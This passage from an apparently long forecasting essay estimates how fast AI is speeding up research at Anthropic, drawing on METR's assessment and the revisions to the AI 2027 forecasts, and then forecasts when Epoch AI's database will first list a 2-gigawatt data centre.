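| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.25 or more | 1, so the statement conveys nothing |

If the company instead wants readers to believe a value 0.2 below the true one, perhaps to stay under a safety threshold, the boundary moves from 1.6 to 2.4, so "large" means 2.4 to 3 and "modest" means 1 to 2.4. In both cases, the statement that goes against the company's interest covers the narrower range, so readers learn more from it.

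If the two incentives are equally strong, they cancel out and the company can report the truth. But readers seldom know which is stronger, and a reader who doesn't know has to allow for any value up to 2.4 when the company says "modest".

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2.

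METR, which saw both versions, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Any bias in this case was therefore towards understatement. The public sentence may have been literally true, but a reader couldn't tell from it whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97.

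In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. METR agreed because of evidence that appeared after the report, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It recommended a larger staff survey with better questions.

The fullest outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Most of those who worked on it judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

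| Estimate | Factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

These figures come from a news site's summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the acceleration an artefact, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

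The factor of 2 is also not quite the quantity in Anthropic's August statement, which was about the effect of AI. METR's factor covers acceleration from any cause, and METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI's part is

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

On these numbers, Anthropic's overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times its earlier pace before AI alone accounted for a doubling. A question about "a twofold acceleration" could therefore resolve either way on the same evidence, depending on whether it counts the overall acceleration or only the part due to AI.

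Outsiders would have struggled to reach METR's estimate themselves. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the models Anthropic has released also fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Including the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration more convincing and raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

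Readers still can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR takes no payment for such work, though it accepts free use of the companies' models and needs their permission to see internal information. Its published conclusion is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own statement because METR saw the data and gains less from the answer, but readers have to take that conclusion on trust.

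Staff estimates are much higher. Anthropic's employees told METR that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In March, the median answer in a poll of 130 research staff had been 4, and Anthropic thought even that somewhat too high. A twelvefold gain is compatible with a doubled pace if it applies to only part of the work. If AI makes 55% of a project 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the project takes

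0.45 + 0.55/12 = 0.50

of the original time.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known outside forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, AI outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027 and then dramatically speeds up AI research. The group has since changed its dates, and it has changed its milestone to an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

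| Date | Forecast | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | March 2027 in the scenario, which is not a median | – |
| December 2025 | Median of late 2029 (Kokotajlo) | A new model, about three years slower than the old one, mostly because it assumes less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Median of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) | METR's revised suite, new models, and an assumed doubling time of about 4 months instead of 5.5 |

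Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, started from a later date and moved by a similar amount in April. Part of that change came from METR replacing its tasks, so the forecast moved because of revised data as well as new progress. The December change looks worse in hindsight. The group moved its forecast later because it expected less early help from AI, but within a year METR estimated that such help had brought Anthropic most of the way to doubling its pace.

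The AI Futures Project also graded its scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the forecast pace, a figure it later raised. If progress stayed at 65% throughout, the 23 months to the scenario's March 2027 date would become 23/0.65 = 35 months, moving the date to March 2028. If progress ran at 65% for nine months and then at the forecast pace, the scenario would be only about three months late.

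Zvi considers current progress several months ahead of the scenario. That depends on the unit, because the scenario's figures describe how much AI speeds up improvements in methods, while METR measures the pace of capabilities as a whole, which also depends on computing power. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Suppose that half of the earlier progress came from computing power and half from methods. To double the total, methods must improve three times as fast:

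0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

In the scenario, AI makes methods improve three times as fast in January 2027, so METR's October estimate would put Anthropic about three months ahead. That estimate is uncertain, however. At METR's lower value of 1.3, methods are improving only 1.6 times as fast, close to what the scenario expected for early 2026, which would put Anthropic well behind.

### Are forecasts of acceleration too early?

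Announced opening dates for data centres are consistently too early. All five of the gigawatt sites that Epoch forecast were late. Forecasts of AI research and capability have a more mixed record.

| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code within six months | More than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 | Probably too early, on production code |
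| *AI 2027*, April 2025: the pace of progress in 2025 | About 65% of that pace, later put higher | Too early |
| OpenAI, October 2025: a research intern by September 2026 | Declared on 6 September 2026 | None, by OpenAI's own grading |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2022: AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 | A Google DeepMind system reached the gold standard in July 2025 | Five years too late |
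| Ryan Greenblatt: a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026 | About 2 at Anthropic, according to METR | Too low, if the two measures are comparable |

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records on other questions. The superforecasters' median forecast for the olympiad was 2035, even later than the experts'. In 2026 the institute again found that recent benchmark results had exceeded its median expert's forecast. In the spring, Todd had also judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

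Forecasts from a company executive and a fast scenario were too early, while those from expert panels and cautious outside analysts were too late. The direction of the error seems to depend on who makes the forecast, but this could easily be chance. If early and late errors were equally likely, two of each would be the most likely result for four forecasts, whereas all five data centres would be late only 3% of the time. The research cases also overlap, since most depend on the same two years of progress.

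None of them resolves a forecast of full automation either. No company has reached the automated coder or the automated researcher, even by its own account, so there is no record from which to estimate delays for either milestone. A forecaster might double the remaining wait until March 2028 because the median gigawatt site took about twice as long as forecast, but that would apply a record of construction delays to a milestone that the company can redefine.

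The evidence supports widening the range around the published dates more than shifting them in one direction. As of April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was a little over two years away, and it had moved by about a year and a half in a single quarter. Zvi reports that a naive extrapolation of METR's result puts AI that develops its own successors less than a year away. METR found no bottleneck that would rule this out, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which forecasters would most need to see.

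## Forecasting the first 2-gigawatt data centre: the methods combined

In late November 2026, the largest data centre in Epoch AI's database was Colossus 2, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power. Extending the growth of past records gives June 2027 as the month when the database will first show a 2,000-megawatt data centre, while Epoch's list of sites under construction gives May 2028.

### The resolution rule

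The question uses the current IT power of a single data centre, as listed in Epoch's public database. Six months after the database first shows a site at 2,000 megawatts, the question resolves to the crossing date then listed, including any revisions Epoch has made. If Epoch has lowered the site below 2,000 megawatts by then, the question stays open. Revisions made after the question resolves don't change the result.

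The six-month wait is needed because the database seems to turn projections into current figures when their dates arrive. In September, Epoch AI projected new capacity at New Carlisle for 19 October, at Lake Mariner in New York for 31 October and at Abilene for 1 November. It logged all three as "buildout progress" on those days. Staff do sometimes change the figures. The September projection for Meta's Prometheus site was 785 megawatts by the end of October, but the late November database lists 676.

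The rule also needs a definition of a single data centre. Epoch AI has no strict distance limit, but as a rule of thumb it groups buildings less than 10 kilometres apart. Even if Epoch merged Colossus 1 with Colossus 2, their planned total would be 1,871 megawatts, still short of 2 gigawatts. Abilene and the Microsoft buildings next to it would total 1,496 megawatts.

### The trend forecast

Epoch AI fitted a line to the six times since mid-2024 that a data centre set a new record for IT power. The record grew by a factor of 2.3 a year, which means it doubled every ten months. From 1,246 megawatts, the number of doublings still needed is

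log₂(2,000 / 1,246) = 0.68,

which takes 6.8 months and gives late June 2027. Epoch's 90% interval for the doubling time, 8 to 13 months, gives mid-May to late August.

Epoch's own trend line reaches 2,000 megawatts in early May because it is already at about 1,400 at the end of November, well above the actual record. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 have both set records since Epoch fitted the line. Refitting it with those two records lengthens the doubling time to 11 months and moves the crossing to early July. The Colossus 2 point is dated 23 November, when Epoch last updated the database.

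The line is fitted to only six or eight points, and in two of the original six, New Carlisle broke its own record. Epoch also refitted the line 10,000 times, each time varying the dates and power figures within their usual errors, and the growth rate ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year. At the slowest of these rates, the record wouldn't reach 2,000 megawatts until January 2028.

### The project forecast

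The table lists the largest planned sites. The power figures come from Epoch AI's ranking of 6 November and the dates from its September projections.

| Site | Projected IT power | Projected date | Trend line on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | February 2027 | 1,710 MW |
| Hyperion (Meta, Louisiana) | 1,632 MW | January 2028 | 3,440 MW |
| New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | March 2028 | 4,090 MW |
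| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 2,263 MW | May 2028 | 4,650 MW |
| Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | December 2028 | – |

Only Fairwater Wisconsin passes 2,000 megawatts, on 13 May 2028. New Carlisle would miss by less than 4%.

The newest figures changed little except for Colossus 2. In September, Epoch expected it to grow from 946 megawatts to 1,531 in one step in February. About half of that expansion had arrived by late November. The rest may take longer than Epoch projected. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026) that further clusters were expected by mid-2027.

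### Why the forecasts are a year apart

A site that nobody has announced could set the next record. Epoch's list includes a planned site only once construction has started. Since a typical project takes about 18 months from land clearing to completion, many of the sites that will open after mid-2028 can't be on the list yet. A list like this will therefore tend to show a slowdown about a year and a half ahead, even if growth isn't going to slow.

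When Epoch fitted a line with one bend to all 11 past and projected records, the bend fell between the past and projected records, and the doubling time after it was 20 months. A real slowdown would produce that bend, but so would an incomplete list. Epoch calls the result "at most weak evidence" of a slowdown and says it is unclear whether one will happen.

For 2027, though, the list is probably right about new sites, because a site that could reach 2,000 megawatts by next summer would already be very large. Only Colossus 2 has a realistic chance of getting there by then. It would have to add 754 megawatts in seven months, about as much as it added between April and November 2026, and Epoch lists only another 285 megawatts.

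Companies may also need less power than the trend implies. In June, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity was growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, faster than the record for power, because newer chips do more computation per watt. It expected the computing record to be back on trend by early 2028 because of Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, neither of which is due to reach 2,000 megawatts. In October, Epoch cut the projected computing capacity of Cedar Rapids by 39%, so computing capacity may also fall short of its trend.

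Averaging the two dates would give December 2027, a month in which no listed site is due to reach 2,000 megawatts. A better method is to forecast each listed site separately and then add the chance that an unlisted one gets there first.

### Slippage and measurement error at the listed sites

Fairwater Wisconsin's date has already moved. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*, an article on the first version of Epoch's database, has Microsoft planning 3 to 3.3 gigawatts there by the end of 2027. A year later, the projection was 2,263 megawatts of IT power, or about 2.7 gigawatts of facility power, in May 2028. The date moved back by about 4.5 months in 12. If it keeps receding at that rate, the remaining 17.5 months will take

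17.5 / (1 − 4.5/12) = 28 months,

which is 1.6 times as long and would end in spring 2029.

Other evidence gives different multiples. Adding four months, the median slippage of the five graded sites, would make the wait 1.2 times as long. But those sites typically took more than twice as long as forecast, and a similar overrun would put Fairwater in late 2029. Epoch may already have allowed for last year's delays, in which case doubling the wait until its new dates would correct for them twice. Fairwater could also cross the threshold before it is finished. Epoch forecasts 737 megawatts in February 2027 and then a single step to 2,263, but buildings usually open one by one. If capacity grew evenly between those two points, the site would pass 2,000 megawatts in late February 2028.

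A reasonable judgement is that the listed sites will take 1.4 times as long as projected, with an 80% range from 0.95 to 2.1 times.

Measurement error affects which sites qualify. Given Epoch's usual error of up to a factor of 1.4, there is about a 32% chance that Fairwater actually has less than 2,000 megawatts and a 44% chance that New Carlisle has more. Assuming that Epoch revises its figures to the true values as evidence arrives, Fairwater has roughly a 70% chance of qualifying and New Carlisle 40%. The 70% may be too high, because the largest of many uncertain estimates is more likely than the others to be an overestimate.

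### The chance of an unlisted expansion or site

Epoch's list recently missed an important expansion of Colossus 2. In June, Epoch expected Colossus 2 to level off in July at the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, and expected no data centre to have meaningfully more until the second half of 2027. By September, the list included the expansion to 1,531 megawatts, and by late November Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s.

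SpaceX would need to add 469 megawatts beyond that plan to reach 2,000. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* describes the company's plans for 2027 and beyond as aggressive, but those plans may be for other sites. In January 2026, Hardwareluxx's *Colossus 2 Supercomputer* gave the planned final size as about 2 gigawatts, but this may not imply any expansion beyond that plan. If the figure was facility power, the 1,531 megawatts already on Epoch's list would cover it, since they amount to 2.1 gigawatts at a ratio of 1.4. A 40% chance of a large enough expansion, most likely around March 2028, seems fair.

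Other sites could also reach 2 gigawatts, such as Hyperion, the New Mexico site or one that hasn't been announced. The Stratos project in Utah could eventually reach 9 gigawatts, but Kiplinger reports that opposition and lawsuits have delayed its start. These sites probably affect the forecast only from late 2028 onwards.

### The combined forecast

The table combines these judgements. The dates assume that waits vary on a logarithmic scale, so a long delay is more likely than an arrival early by the same amount.

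| Site | Chance of ever qualifying | Median date if it does | 80% range | Chance by end of June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 70% | December 2028 | April 2028 to November 2029 | 14% |
| New Carlisle | 40% | September 2028 | February 2028 to July 2029 | 13% |
| Colossus 2, after another expansion | 40% | March 2028 | September 2027 to February 2029 | 27% |
| Any other site | 70% | November 2029 | December 2028 to April 2031 | 1% |

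The milestone is reached as soon as one site qualifies. If the sites are independent, the chance that at least one does so by the end of June 2028 is

1 − 0.86 × 0.87 × 0.73 × 0.99 = 46%.

Repeating this for other dates gives the whole distribution:

| By the end of | Chance that the milestone has been reached |
|---|---|
| June 2027 | 1% |
| December 2027 | 15% |
| June 2028 | 46% |
| December 2028 | 72% |
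| June 2029 | 86% |
| December 2029 | 92% |

**The 10% date is November 2027, the median is July 2028 and the 90% date is October 2029.**

The median is only two months after Fairwater's projected date, even though Fairwater itself is forecast to be seven months late. Any of several candidates could be first, which almost makes up for the delay at each one.

The sites aren't fully independent, since shortages could delay them all. If every site except Colossus 2 were delayed by the same proportion, the median would move to August 2028 and the 90% date to December 2029.

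The forecast gives the plain trend almost no weight, which may be overconfident. A 10% chance that the record keeps doubling every ten months, for reasons nobody has foreseen, would make the median only a month earlier, but it would move the 10% date from November to about the end of July 2027.

### Changing the assumptions

| Change | Median | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | July 2028 | – |
| Count facility power instead of IT power | About June 2027 | 13 months earlier |
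| Accept the end-of-2027 date for Fairwater | December 2027 | 7 months earlier |
| Listed sites take exactly as long as projected | March 2028 | 5 months earlier |
| Listed sites take twice as long as projected | February 2029 | 6 months later |
| Colossus 2 is certain to expand again | March 2028 | 5 months earlier |
| Colossus 2 does not expand again | November 2028 | 4 months later |

The choice of unit affects the forecast most. At a ratio of 1.4, Colossus 2 already has 1,744 megawatts of facility power and will pass 2,000 during its current expansion. The June date allows for that expansion taking about twice as long as Epoch projected. But at a ratio of 1.3, the finished site would have only 1,990 megawatts. The first site to reach 2,000 might then be New Carlisle in 2028, or Abilene in late 2027 if Epoch counted the neighbouring Microsoft buildings as part of it.

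A forecast based on Musk's dates would have put the milestone at a date that has already passed. At the pace he claimed in January 2026, Colossus 2 would have reached 2 gigawatts by about July.

In November 2025, the trend forecast was later than the date given for Fairwater, the reverse of their order now. Only three of the records had been set by then. A line through them doubles every 15 months and crosses 2,000 megawatts in June 2028, half a year after the date then given for Fairwater. Since then, the trend forecast has moved a year earlier and Fairwater's date has moved several months later. This comparison makes the trend look better than it would have at the time, because it uses today's figures for the three records, whereas the first version of the database covered only 13 sites and counted facility power.

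Choosing the unit is part of defining the question. Among the assumptions about the world, the delay at the listed sites has the largest effect on the median. Changing the assumption from no delay to a doubled wait moves the median by 11 months, while changing it from a certain expansion of Colossus 2 to no expansion moves it by 8 months.

An early test of that assumption is whether Fairwater Wisconsin doubles from 369 to 737 megawatts on 20 February 2027, as Epoch projects. If a new image or a statement from Microsoft shows that it did so on time, the median should move towards March 2028. If the site is still at 369 megawatts in the summer, early 2029 becomes more likely. An entry for 20 February in Epoch's log wouldn't confirm the increase, because it could be the old projection rather than a new observation. For Colossus 2, relevant evidence would be a permit, new land clearing or a SpaceX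 filing that describes capacity beyond 1,531 megawatts.
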